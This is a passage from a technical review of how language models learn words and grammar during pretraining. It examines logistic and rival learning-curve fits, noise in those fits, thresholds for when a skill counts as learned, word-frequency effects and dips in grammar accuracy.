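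Under sign descent, both factors a and b in the multiplicative model grow by η at every step, so the skill's frequency does not affect how fast its strength grows. If the factors start near zero, the strength is R = (ηt)² until it reaches S, where it stops. The curve is a quadratic with a sharp corner at the top, and its log-time slope at half strength is 4. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) derives the same quadratic growth for spectral descent, a related method for whole matrices. Under spectral descent, all components of a deep linear network start to rise together instead of one after another. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) shows that sign descent makes it easier to escape the flat regions that cause plateaus in such product models.

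Actual Adam averages gradients over recent batches, so learning speed should still depend somewhat on how often a skill occurs. Suppose a skill occurs in a fraction q of batches and shares its parameters with no other skill. Roughly, its average gradient is then proportional to q and Adam's divisor to √q, so its learning speed is proportional to √q. Pythia's batches hold 2.1 million tokens, so this would affect only very rare skills. Learning speed depended more strongly on frequency in the parity networks of Michaud and colleagues, which were also trained with Adam, so this calculation leaves something out.

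Random variation between batches seems to be less of a problem. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that this variation does not fundamentally change the stage-by-stage learning of deep linear networks (*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*).

### The rival curves

A logistic curve will fit almost anything that goes up and levels off. Its fit only means something in comparison with other functions.

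| Function | Formula | Fitted numbers | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | F + (C − F)/(1 + exp(−k(x − m))) | 4 | One S |
| Double logistic | F plus two logistic rises, each with its own height, slope and midpoint | 7 | Two rises with a plateau between them |
| Power law | C − A·t^(−γ) | 3 | Concave, ever slower |
| Spline-based additive model | Many short pieces joined smoothly | Depends on the smoothing | Almost any, including dips |
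| Single step | F before time m, C after it | 3 | One jump |

The double logistic suits a skill learned in two stages. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (Ma, Wang and Chai, 2024) uses it because its word curves temporarily flattened partway through.

The power law is the standard choice for learning curves in general. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, reports that studies often find a good fit for a power law with an offset, although some found clear deviations. Past the midpoint, a power law is hard to distinguish from a logistic in log time, because the logistic's remaining distance to its ceiling is close to (m/t)^β, a power law, so the choice between them has to rest on the early checkpoints. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) uses a sigmoid-like function that includes the power law as a special case, and it extrapolated more accurately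 than the plain power law.

Even if one type of curve clearly fit best, that would not identify the mechanism behind it. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) describes three mechanisms that produce power-law curves of indistinguishable shape, including differences between learners and a long tail of rare situations.

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) tracked single tokens in single contexts, where surprisal often rises again after falling, so they fitted splines. Each spline joins 25 pieces along the logarithm of the training step. A spline fit doesn't explain learning, but it can be compared with a logistic fit. If the spline predicts new data much better, the real curve has some structure, such as a dip, that the logistic misses.

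### Noise and the choice between curves

Accuracy on n items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy. For a 20-item task at 50% accuracy, this is √(0.25/20), or about 11 percentage points, so a score of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy between about 28% and 72%. With 100 items the standard error is 5 points, and with 2,500 it is 1 point. A fit should use the binomial likelihood, which accounts for this sampling error, or at least give noisier points less weight.

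The errors at different checkpoints are not independent, because every checkpoint is tested on the same 20 items. If those items are unusually easy, the points can look smooth and still all be too high. One way to account for this is to draw items at random with replacement, keeping each item's results from all checkpoints together, and refit the curve. After a thousand repetitions, the spread of the fitted midpoints and slopes shows how much they depend on the particular items.

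Pooling many small tasks also reduces the noise, but the curve then describes the average rather than any single task. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, measured how AI agents improve over 12 hours of work on 134 tasks, which is learning while working on a task rather than in pretraining. Single tasks had long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and reversals. Averaged over all the tasks, a logistic in log time accounted for at least 99.7% of the variation in each agent's curve, and the fitting error fell steadily as the team averaged more tasks. The fit is also helped by the curves recording the best score so far, which can't fall. A smooth average can consist entirely of jumps, as in the earlier example of a hundred test items.

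To compare two functions on one skill, a common tool is the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = 2K − 2 ln(likelihood)

where K is the number of fitted quantities and a lower value is better. For normally distributed errors of unknown size and N checkpoints, the likelihood term is N times the logarithm of the mean squared error, plus a constant. A double logistic has three more parameters than a single one, so it pays a penalty of 6. With 20 checkpoints, it has to cut the squared error by 26% just to break even. The usual correction for small samples raises that to about 52%. *Curves Ahead* (2025), a study of how people steer along curved paths, treats models within 2 units of each other as comparable, which is a common convention. The criterion assumes independent errors, so with repeated test items a lead of 3 or 4 units shouldn't count for much either.

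Comparing functions by their held-out error requires fewer assumptions. The analyst fits each function to some of the checkpoints and measures its error on the rest. Leaving out scattered checkpoints tests whether a function describes the curve's shape, while leaving out the last third tests whether it can forecast. The results may differ, so *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes the best-fitting class of curves from the best-predictive one. To test whether a skill follows an S-shaped curve, it makes most sense to leave out blocks of checkpoints around the rise and score them on test items not used in the fit.

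### A jump between two checkpoints

Suppose accuracy is 2% at step 5,000 and 97% at step 6,000, with no checkpoint in between. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100%, a logistic through both points has a k of about 0.0074 per step. If the floor and ceiling are fitted too, at about 2% and 97%, every larger k fits about as well, up to an instantaneous jump. Fitting software will often return an enormous slope, which reflects where the program stopped searching. The data establish only that the rise from 10% to 90% took less than 1,000 steps and that its midpoint lies between steps 5,000 and 6,000, so it is sensible to report those bounds.

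When checkpoints are evenly spaced, the same rise between two of them implies a steeper minimum slope later in training. A rise from 10% to 90% between steps 1,000 and 2,000 implies a log-time slope of at least 6.3, which an ordinary multiplicative curve could have. Between steps 5,000 and 6,000, the same rise implies a slope of at least 24, and the multiplicative model would need a starting strength of about e^(−24) of the final one to match it. Chang and colleagues avoided this unevenness by increasing the interval between checkpoints in proportion to training time, from 100 steps at the start to 25,000 at the end, so they needed only 222 checkpoints for a million-step run.

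### When a skill counts as learned

Some studies estimate only when in training each skill emerges. To do this, they set an emergence threshold, the score at which a skill counts as having emerged. An absolute threshold, such as 50% correct, allows direct comparisons between models. A relative threshold, set as a fraction of the model's own best score, marks when the model did most of its learning, even if it learned little. The choice of threshold can change the order in which skills seem to emerge.

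Relative thresholds have to allow for chance. On a four-option test, guessing scores 25% on average. If a model's best score is 60%, half of that is 30%. On 20 items, a model that only guesses has a 38% chance of scoring at least 30% at any one checkpoint. It has only a 4% chance of reaching 42.5%, which is halfway between chance and the best score. Taking the date from the fitted curve is safer still, because one lucky score affects it less.

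Chang and Bergen apply this halfway rule to surprisal, where a model can reach the halfway point while still giving the correct word a very low probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, chance surprisal is 10.8. If the model's best surprisal is 1.0, a probability of 0.37, the halfway point is 5.9, a probability of about 0.003. Ma and colleagues therefore also average over thresholds from 50% to 95% of the way. Averaging made a large difference when they compared ordinary training with a method that adds practice and a teacher model's demonstrations. For common words in one of their two text collections, the new method was about seven times faster at the 50% threshold but only 1.7 times faster on the average over thresholds.

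Using a threshold assumes that the curve moves roughly in one direction. For measures that rise and fall, Ficarra and colleagues instead count a word as learned once changes in its curve stay within a set tolerance. Some curves never settle, so those words have no date of learning. This is presumably why the regression for one measure covers only 197 of 262 words.

Statisticians call a skill censored if it has not emerged by the last checkpoint, since it may still emerge later. Leaving out skills that have not emerged by step 143,000 makes the average take-off time too early, and entering 143,000 as their take-off time does the same to a lesser degree. Survival analysis avoids this bias by including censored skills in the likelihood. If G(t) is the modelled probability that a skill has emerged by time t, a skill still missing at the last checkpoint T contributes 1 − G(T). A skill that emerged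 between checkpoints t₁ and t₂ contributes G(t₂) − G(t₁), and one already present at the first checkpoint t₀ contributes G(t₀).

A threshold defined only relative to a model's best score can miss censored cases, because even a model that never learns has a best score. A model that guesses afresh on 20 four-option items at each of 50 checkpoints has an 88% chance of scoring 45% or more at least once. A skill should get a take-off time only if the model's score on it exceeds chance by a clear margin.

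## Words

Chang and Bergen's study of word learning produced the first large set of logistic fits to the skills of language models. Words are convenient skills to study because the multiplicative model ties a skill's timing to its frequency, and word frequency is easy to count.

Chang and Bergen trained two transformers, GPT-2 and BERT, and two LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text token by token and carries a running summary forward. GPT-2 and one LSTM predict a word from the text before it, while BERT and the other LSTM also see the text after it. The models had 37 to 109 million parameters and trained for a million steps on books and Wikipedia. Using 208 checkpoints per model, Chang and Bergen fitted a logistic curve against the logarithm of the training step for each of 611 words in each model, 2,444 curves in total.

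They date each word's take-off, which they call its age of acquisition, with the halfway rule described earlier. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, chance surprisal is 14.9 bits. (Bits are surprisal in base-2 logarithms, and one bit is 0.69 of the natural-log units used so far.)

The logarithm of a word's frequency alone explained 91% to 94% of the variance in log take-off time, depending on the model. Adding the word's length, concreteness, lexical class and the length of the sentences it occurs in raised this only to 92% to 95%. The first words the models learned included "the", "and" and "was", and the last included "giraffe", "popsicle" and "zebra". For children, log-frequency explained about 1% of the variance in age of acquisition, the age at which half of them say a word.

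### How much later do rare words take off?

The multiplicative model predicts how much later rare words should come, as well as their order. If take-off time is proportional to 1/p, then

log₁₀(take-off time) = constant − log₁₀ p = constant − 0.43 ln p

so log₁₀ take-off time should fall by 0.43 for each natural-log unit of frequency. The 91% to 94% can't confirm this, because it measures how closely the words follow a straight line and not how steep the line is. Take-off times proportional to p^(−0.25) could give just as high a figure. Chang and Bergen plot the line for one of their models but do not print its slope. Their results therefore support the predicted order and leave the predicted margin open.

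It is also doubtful that −0.43 is the right slope to expect from these runs. The learning rate warmed up over the first 10,000 steps, and many words probably took off well before the warm-up ended. Ma and colleagues, who took most of their GPT-2 settings from Chang and Bergen, found that the average curve for words from the same children's checklist reached the halfway mark at about step 1,000. If a word takes off during the warm-up, and its take-off time is proportional to 1/p when measured in cumulative learning rate, then that time is proportional to 1/√p when measured in steps.

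Adam makes the expected slope even shallower. A batch of 128 sentence pairs held roughly 3,900 tokens, so many of the tracked words were missing from most batches. By the earlier rough estimate for Adam, the learning speed for these words would be proportional to the square root of the share of batches they occur in. In the extreme case of sign descent, frequency would not affect learning speed.

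| Training method | Take-off time in steps | Change in log₁₀ take-off time per unit of ln p |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, constant learning rate | p^(−1) | −0.43 |
| Adam, as measured on parity networks | p^(−0.81) | −0.35 |
| Gradient descent, during warm-up | p^(−1/2) | −0.22 |
| Adam on rare words, during warm-up | p^(−1/4) | −0.11 |
| Sign descent | the same for all p | 0 |

So a slope of −0.1 or −0.2 in these runs would not be evidence against the multiplicative model, although it is far from −0.43. The rows differ greatly in practice because word frequencies are so unequal. By Zipf's law, the k-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k. The 10,000th word would take 10,000 times as long to learn as the first under the top row, and ten times as long under the fourth. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) studies this problem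 in a model that predicts each word from the one before. It finds that gradient descent gets worse as the vocabulary grows when frequencies follow Zipf's law.

The relation may not be a pure power law. For the two models that read only left to right, a curve fitted slightly better than a straight line, mainly because of the most frequent words. Chang and Bergen suggest that the models may learn function words more slowly, or that very frequent words reach a lower limit because no word can take off before training begins. Warm-up might also contribute, since it crowds early take-offs together on a logarithmic axis.

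### The plateau at a word's base rate

Many of the curves do not look like a single S. They start at chance and then move toward the word's unigram surprisal, which is the surprisal of a model that ignores context and gives every word a probability equal to its overall frequency. Some curves flatten at that level before they fall further.

| Word's frequency | Unigram surprisal | Change from chance (14.9 bits) |
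|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | −8.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 bits | −4.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 bits | −1.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 bits | +1.7 |

A model's predictions of a word rarer than about 1 in 30,000 get worse before they get better, because an untrained model gives the word a probability higher than its actual frequency. Chang and Bergen saw this with "lollipop".

To check that the pattern was general, they compared the models' predictions on 16,000 held-out sequences with the unigram distribution. In all four models, the predictions moved towards that distribution and later away from it. They then did the same with bigram probabilities, which depend only on the neighbouring word. This bigram stage is more surprising in a transformer, which has no built-in preference for adjacent words, than in an LSTM, which reads words in sequence.

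A word's learning curve therefore covers at least two skills, knowing how common the word is and knowing where it belongs. For common words, the first skill can be enough to pass the halfway mark. One of the LSTMs eventually reached 4.4 bits on "for", so the halfway mark was about 9.6 bits, or a probability of about 1 in 800. "For" appears more often than once in 800 words of English, so a model that predicted it at its base rate everywhere would pass the mark. The take-off time of such a word mostly reflects when the model learned the word's frequency, so some of the strong relation between frequency and take-off time comes from the measure.

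The word "for" also shows how a logistic fit can go wrong. Its fitted curve started from a surprisal of 156,753.5 bits and had its midpoint at 10^(−9.6) steps, long before the first step of training. The software had fitted the data with the far tail of a very large S-curve. That tail is practically a power law, with an exponent of about 0.4 if the word's surprisal at step 100 was between 1 and 10 bits above its final value. Chang and Bergen avoided the problem by using the halfway mark instead of the fitted midpoint, which gives a sensible estimate of when the word was learned even if the fitted curve is unrealistic.

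Ma and colleagues saved checkpoints from step 2 onwards to follow the early phase more closely. They found the same plateau, which led them to use the double logistic. The height of each fitted plateau closely matched the unigram surprisal, which is good evidence that the extra rise describes something real. Researchers still commonly fit curves to words in this way. *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (2026) trains models to predict action words from the visual scenes before and after the action. It estimates when each word is learned by fitting a curve over log training steps, following Ma and colleagues.

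The double logistic is compatible with the multiplicative model if each rise is a separate skill. A word then involves two skills, each with its own frequency. For the second rise, the relevant frequency is how often contexts that call for the word appear, which is harder to count than the word itself.

### The case against assuming an S

Ficarra and colleagues object to the logistic on more general grounds. Fitting it means assuming the curve's shape in advance, which they consider unnecessary when the shape is unknown. They smoothed their curves with a moving average instead.

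In their experiments, the shape of the curve depended heavily on the measure. They trained GPT-2 models on three collections of text and followed each word with nine measures. A word's surprisal mostly fell in places where the word belongs. It rose where another word comes next, as it should when a model learns where not to expect the word. Some of the measures that weight contexts by the model's own probabilities, not by real text, neither rose nor fell consistently.

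The link between a word's frequency and when it was learned also depended on how learning was measured. In the models trained on the largest collection, about 600 million words, log-frequency alone explained 61% of the variance in learning time when the measure was surprisal in contexts where the word belongs. It explained 57% when the measure was distance from a much larger model's predictions, and 6% when it was surprisal in contexts where the word does not belong.

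Even the 61% is well below Chang and Bergen's figures for nearly the same measure. Ficarra and colleagues suspect their smaller training sets are the reason, because dates became more predictable as the training set grew. The definition of the date may also matter. They date a word to the point where its curve settles, near the end of learning, whereas the halfway mark often falls while models are learning base rates.

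The objection is fair for measures that rise and fall. But an S-curve with an extra step is a reasonable description of a word's surprisal in contexts where the word belongs. Replacing that curve with a moving average would lose the slope parameter, which is needed to tell the multiplicative model from a linear one.

### Slopes near one

*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) measured that slope. The paper mainly compares how fast children and models learn from additional language. Its models are GPT-2 networks with 124 million parameters, trained on 24 million words from the CHILDES archive of transcribed speech to and by children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. Frank tracked 609 of Chang and Bergen's words, averaged each word's surprisal over about 50 held-out contexts, and fitted a four-parameter logistic curve against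 the logarithm of the amount of training data.

Frank plotted learning curves for such models in two ways. The first was to follow a single run from checkpoint to checkpoint over 20 passes through the same text. The second was to train separate models on increasing amounts of text and measure each at its best point. For this, Frank used 18 nested subsets of the data, from 0.5 to 24 million words, and trained ten models on each with different random seeds, for a total of 180 models.

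Both methods gave log-time slopes near 1. In the 180 models, the median slope was 1.16, and the middle half of the words had slopes between 0.93 and 1.46. Architecture made little difference. When Frank converted Chang and Bergen's published fits to the same units, all four of their models had similar slopes. Those runs had a long warm-up, which steepens curves measured in steps, so correcting for it would make their curves even flatter. Frank's runs had no warm-up.

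A curve with a log-time slope of 1 has no slow start when plotted against ordinary time. In Frank's terms, it is a pure accumulator, in which each new exposure to a word counts as much as the one before.

Children's curves are much steeper. Frank used reports from the parents of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, who had marked on a checklist which words their child said at three or more ages. The data came from five collections, three in American English, one in Norwegian and one in Japanese. In Frank's fitted model, the log-odds that a child says a word are the child's ability minus the word's difficulty, and ability grows in proportion to the logarithm of age. The constant of proportionality, κ (kappa), corresponds to the log-time slope and was between 10.6 and 13.3. At these values, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by more than 1,000, while doubling the training data multiplies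 a language model's equivalent odds by about 2.2.

To check whether the contrast comes from using two different statistical models, Frank also fitted the four-parameter curve used for the language models to the share of children who did not yet say each word. The typical slopes were then between 6.3 and 10.2, still far above 1, so the method can evidently detect a steep curve. The difference between the measures is harder to correct for. Saying a word is all-or-nothing, while surprisal is graded, and a yes-or-no measure can make gradual learning look sudden, which may explain part of the gap between children and models.

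The 180-model series has its own weakness, a narrow range of data. A curve with a slope of 1 goes from 10% to 90% of its rise over an 81-fold increase in data, but the largest of Frank's data sets is only 48 times the size of the smallest. For many words the fit must therefore extrapolate one or both ends of the curve, and errors there affect the slope. Following single runs gave a similar answer, so the result probably doesn't depend on this extrapolation.

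### What the multiplicative model predicts for the same curves

Frank doesn't test the multiplicative model, so comparing it with his results takes a separate calculation and an assumption about how skill strength relates to surprisal. The simplest assumption is that they change in proportion, so that when a word has reached 30% of its final strength, 30% of its total drop in surprisal has happened. The earlier example, a skill that starts at a thousandth of its final strength, then has a log-time slope of 6.9, about six times the 1.16 that Frank measured. At a slope of 1.16, getting from 10% to 90% of the drop takes a 44-fold increase in training time, compared with roughly a doubling at 6.9.

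If we instead assume that outstanding surprisal behaves like the squared loss in the parity problem, the slope at the halfway point changes only slightly, to 7.1. If strength corresponds to the word's probability, which may be more realistic, surprisal has no slow start and its log-time slope is only about 2.

The 180 models need a different formula because they differ in the amount of data, not in training time. Nam and colleagues' extended model, in which a skill needs a certain number of examples, gives a slope of 3 at half strength, again if surprisal changes in step with strength. Their actual networks learned more abruptly than that. Every version of the theory predicts a curve about two to six times as steep as the ones Frank found.

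### Could words start out partly learned?

A larger starting strength would make the predicted curve shallower, but a slope of 1 would require a word to begin at 27% of its final strength.

This doesn't agree with the data, because Chang and Bergen's curves begin at chance. If "for" had started 27% of the way from 14.9 to 4.4 bits, its surprisal at step 0 would have been about 12.1 bits, which corresponds to a probability seven times higher than chance.

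Frank's logistic has a free starting level, so the fit treats whatever strength a word has at the beginning as part of the baseline, and the slope describes only the rise from there. A word that starts at 27% then has a slope of about 2.0. Raising the starting strength further brings the slope closer to the linear model's 1.4, but never below it. The median word's slope is 1.16. A head start can't produce a curve that flat, so something else must be stretching the rise over a longer period.

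### Many contexts under one curve

The averaging itself could make a word's curve shallow, because each point is a mean over about 50 contexts. Predicting "eat" after "what do you want to" may be a different skill from predicting it in a sentence about moths and wool, with a different frequency and take-off time. If each context has a steep S-curve but the curves rise at different times, their average is shallow.

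Suppose that every context has the same log-time slope β and contributes the same drop in surprisal, and that the logarithms of the take-off times follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. To a good approximation, the slope b of the averaged curve is given by

1/b² = 1/β² + 0.30σ²

With β = 6.9, a slope of 1 requires σ = 1.8. Since e^1.8 is 6.0, one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of six in take-off time. If the median context took off at step 3,000, about two thirds of the contexts would take off between steps 500 and 18,000. (The formula matches the overall width of the curves. Matching their steepness at the midpoint instead gives a factor of about five.)

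Frank's data on children provide a partial check, because pooling children who learn at different ages flattens curves in the same way. Frank simulated this effect for five collections of data. In the Norwegian collection, the fitted differences in children's efficiency make the age at which they learn a word vary with a standard deviation of only about 20%. According to the formula, this alone cuts the slope to 56% of its true value, and Frank's simulation gave 57%. The agreement is looser for the other four collections, where the formula gives 66% to 76% and the simulation gave 59% to 98%.

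The next table shows how much take-off times must vary to flatten different kinds of curve to the slopes Frank found. Each entry is one standard deviation in take-off time, expressed as a multiplicative factor.

| Slope of each context's curve | Spread needed for a slope of 1.16 | Spread needed for a slope of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 (multiplicative, surprisal parallel to strength) | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| 3 (multiplicative, growing data sets) | 4.2 | 5.5 |
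| 2 (multiplicative, probability parallel to strength) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 1.4 (linear model) | 2.4 | 3.6 |

None of these spreads is implausible. If take-off time is proportional to 1/p, a spread of 4.7 only requires the contexts' frequencies to vary by the same factor, and word frequencies vary by far more. As independent support, Chang and colleagues found that the loss on single tokens in single contexts often changes suddenly.

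The unigram plateau is a special case of the same effect. If a word made half its progress when the model learned its base rate, and the other half after 22 times as much training, its curve would have the same overall width as one with a slope of 1.16. This could account for some of the flatness within single runs. It explains less in the 180-model series, where even the smallest model had seen half a million words and should already have known the base rates of all but the rarer ones.

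The main problem for the mixture account is that the slopes are so similar. For the middle half of the words to have slopes between 0.93 and 1.46, their spreads would have to lie between about 3.4 and 6.9. The account doesn't explain why so many different words, in several architectures, have slopes near 1, whereas Frank's accumulator predicts a slope of 1 without adjusting a spread. However, the slopes could be similar because context frequencies might be similarly skewed for most words, just as word frequencies follow Zipf's law across texts.

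The flatness Frank measured is real, but it doesn't refute the multiplicative model, because averaging removes most of the information about how steep the underlying curves were. Increasing the slope from 2 to 6.9 raises the required spread only from 3.6 to 4.7, and a linear model with a spread of 2.4 would work just as well. Frank treats words as candidates for the "quanta" of Michaud and colleagues, the separate units whose acquisition adds up to a smooth scaling law. If the mixture account is right, words are too large to be quanta, and the units are more like single uses of a word.

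## Grammar

On grammar tests, accuracy often falls for part of training. Averaging many rising curves can't produce a fall, though it can flatten an S-curve, which may be what happens with words.

### Minimal pairs

The usual grammar test compares two sentences that differ as little as possible:

- Whose hat should Tonya wear?
- Whose should Tonya wear hat?

BLiMP is a collection of 67,000 pairs of English sentences in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. The pairs are divided into 67 sets of 1,000, called paradigms, each covering one construction. The paradigms form 12 broader groups, such as subject-verb agreement. A model that knows nothing about a construction should score about 50%.

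A model can score below that 50%, because one that always prefers the wrong sentence scores 0%. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on 100 million tokens of web text, and it finished below 50% on nine paradigms. Its worst score was 20.9%, on pairs that test where "only" must appear for "ever" to be allowed. The sampling error on 1,000 pairs is at most 1.6 points, so that score is too low to be the result of guessing, and the model had learned something that favoured the wrong sentence.

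### The shapes of 670 curves

Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), in *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, sorted the learning curves of ten models on all 67 paradigms by shape. Four were small Llama models with 3 or 11 million parameters, which they trained on 10 or 100 million tokens. The other six were Pythia models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters. To help classify the shapes by eye, they fitted each curve with a fifth-degree polynomial, which can change direction up to four times, rather than a logistic.

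| Shape | Llama (268 curves) | Pythia (402 curves) |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid early rise, then level ("power law") | 33% | 46% |
| S-shaped | 12% | 13% |
| U-shaped | 12% | 4% |
| Flat throughout | 15% | 15% |
| Lasting decline, endless oscillation and similar | 27% | 22% |

The S-shaped curves come from the small models. They make up nearly half of the curves for the 14-million-parameter Pythia and none of the curves for the larger Pythias. Taken at face value, these results suggest that large models learn grammar without a slow start.

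The choice of checkpoints offers a simpler explanation. Bunzeck and Zarrieß used ten checkpoints from the first tenth of training and nine from the rest. If each group was evenly spaced, the first Pythia checkpoint came after about 3 billion tokens. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) found that the 1-billion-parameter Pythia goes from about 50% to above 90% on subject-verb agreement between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. Most of that rise would be over by the first or second measurement, and the rest would look like a power law or a flat line. The smallest Pythia learns later, so the checkpoints can capture its slow start. We therefore can't tell from the table whether large models follow S-curves.

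Some of the flat curves reflect the test's design more than how models learn grammar. In one paradigm that models get right almost from the start of training, the correct sentence contains a possessive such as "her" and the wrong one a reflexive such as "herself". Bunzeck and Zarrieß point out that "her" is far more common, about 27 times as common in one large web corpus. A model that had learned only word frequencies would therefore pass.

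### When grammar takes off

The largest set of grammar checkpoints comes from models trained on Chinese. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ZhoBLiMP*, wrote 118 Chinese paradigms of 300 pairs each and trained Pythia-style models of five sizes, from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 3 billion tokens of Chinese books. With three seeds per size and 47 checkpoints per run, they had 705 checkpoints. For most phenomena, accuracy barely changed over the first 100 million tokens, then climbed steeply and levelled off at around 1 billion tokens.

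In *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026) studied how, during training, a model's internal activations come to predict activity in the left half of the human brain better than in the right half. To find out which ability develops in step with this asymmetry, they fitted a four-parameter logistic curve to the average BLiMP accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model against the logarithm of training tokens, using ten checkpoints. The transition came at around 10 billion tokens. Ten points are enough to locate the rise of such a curve but not to estimate its steepness well, and the steepness for any one paradigm is even harder to infer from an average over 67.

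| Models | Main rise in tokens | Tokens per step | Main rise in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, five sizes | 100 million to 1 billion | 16,384 | 6,100 to 61,000 |
| Pythia, 1 billion (agreement only) | 128 million to 4 billion | 2.1 million | 64 to 2,000 |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | around 10 billion | 4.2 million | around 2,400 |

OLMo-2 is the slowest of the three in tokens, while the Chinese models are by far the slowest in steps. Learning grammar evidently takes both enough text and enough updates, so a take-off time measured in tokens or steps alone does not carry over between model families. In experiments with small Romanian models, *BLiMP-RO* (2026) found that grammatical accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of training text, and that more text helps even with the same number of updates.

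If the Chinese models go from 10% to 90% of their total rise between 100 million and 1 billion tokens, their log-time slope is about 1.9, far below the 6.9 in the multiplicative example. Averaging over many paradigms and 15 runs flattens the slope. But warm-up steepens it, and that lasted for the first tenth of training (about 300 million tokens).

Model size seems to affect how much grammar a model learns more than it affects when learning starts. Final BLiMP accuracy in Pythia rises from 65% at 14 million parameters to 82% at 410 million, and stays there up to 1.4 billion. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues tested 32 handwritten items of the "He wears boots" kind. In both the 70-million and the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, the preference for the right form starts to grow by about 100 million tokens. It levels off between 1 and 10 billion tokens, when the right form is about 30 times as probable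 as the wrong one. According to the multiplicative formula, the 12-billion-parameter model should start about three times later during warm-up because its learning rate is about eight times lower (√8 is 2.8), but the researchers report no such delay. They read the turning points off graphs, though, so they could have missed a smaller delay.

The same study concludes that models learn word meaning after word form, because their embeddings, the vectors that represent words, settle much later. In Pythia, the embeddings level off only after 100 billion tokens. But the study measures how similar each vector is to its own final version. This similarity necessarily peaks at the last checkpoint, and a falling learning rate helps it level off. The measure shows when the vectors stop changing, which may be long after the model can use the words.

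*CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) provides better evidence that models learn meaning late. It tests whether a model given "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt" assigns a higher probability to Gianna having provided the receipt than to Nancy having provided it. In OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, accuracy on such items improved gradually from about 10 billion tokens to the end of training, whereas accuracy on BLiMP had levelled off near 80% by about 50 billion tokens.

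The mix of languages in the training data affects when a model learns grammar, in the direction that a frequency account predicts. OLMo-2 was trained mostly on English, and Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier found that its French and Chinese grammar improved later and more slowly than its English grammar. The tests differ between the languages, so the length of the delay can't be checked against a 1/p law.

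### How "any" goes wrong first

In at least four of the Chinese phenomena, accuracy dips at around 100 million tokens before it recovers. Liu and colleagues fitted their curves with

F(n) = P∞ − (P∞ − P₀)·exp(−αn^β) + k·U((n − n₀)/s), where U(x) = −x/(1 + x²)

and n is the number of tokens read. The first two terms describe a rise from P₀ to P∞. The last term produces the dip. With a positive k, it raises the curve slightly before n₀ and lowers it afterwards, by at most k/2. The formula describes a U-shape but doesn't explain it.

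To find a cause, the team looked closely at one paradigm in the 410-million-parameter model. Translated word for word, a typical pair is "That man will do what?" and "Any man will do what?" The second is unacceptable because this kind of question does not license "any". The team split each sentence after "man" and compared the two versions part by part:

1. Over the first million tokens, the model came to prefer "any man" to "that man" as an opening. It had no preference about the rest of the sentence, so accuracy fell.
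2. Between 10 and 100 million tokens, its preference about the opening reversed.
3. At around 100 million tokens, it also began to find "will do what?" more probable after "that man" than after "any man", and accuracy rose.

Liu and colleagues suggest that models first learn what is likely within a phrase and only later learn dependencies across a sentence. Similarly, *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, 2021) found that models early in training behave like a bag of words, which ignores word order, and later behave more like a model of short word sequences.

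However, the opening alone breaks no rule, because a Chinese sentence can start with "any", as in the equivalent of "Anyone can go". The preference in the first step and its reversal in the second therefore reflect which openings are common. The reversal could raise accuracy even if the model hasn't learned the rule, so only the third step is clear evidence of grammar.

### Two rules in competition

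The slope of a logistic curve is k(y − F)(C − y)/(C − F). While y is between the floor F and a higher ceiling C, every factor is positive, so the curve can only rise. The same is true of the multiplicative equation dR/dt = 2ηpR(S − R), and of any sum or average of such curves. Accuracy can dip only if the model learns something that counts against the right answer.

Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 GPT-2 models with different seeds on Wikipedia text and tested them on verb agreement every 100 steps. Accuracy on sentences that required a plural verb rose sharply at the start and then dropped, while accuracy on those that required a singular verb first dropped and then rose. The models seem to default to plural verbs at first and learn agreement later.

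Two multiplicative skills are enough to produce a dip. Suppose each starts at a thousandth of its final strength, and the default is useful ten times as often as the agreement rule. The default then reaches half strength at 50 million tokens and the rule at 500 million. In units of log-probability, the default's final strength is 2 and the rule's is 4. The rule always favours the right verb, while the default favours the right verb in half of the pairs and the wrong verb in the rest. Other features of the sentences add a random amount to each pair, with a standard deviation of 2.

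| Tokens | Default | Rule | Accuracy where default is wrong | Accuracy where default is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50 million | 1.00 | 0.01 | 31% | 69% | 50% |
| 100 million | 2.00 | 0.02 | 16% | 84% | 50% |
| 250 million | 2.00 | 0.12 | 17% | 86% | 51% |
| 500 million | 2.00 | 2.00 | 50% | 98% | 74% |
| 1 billion | 2.00 | 4.00 | 84% | 100% | 92% |

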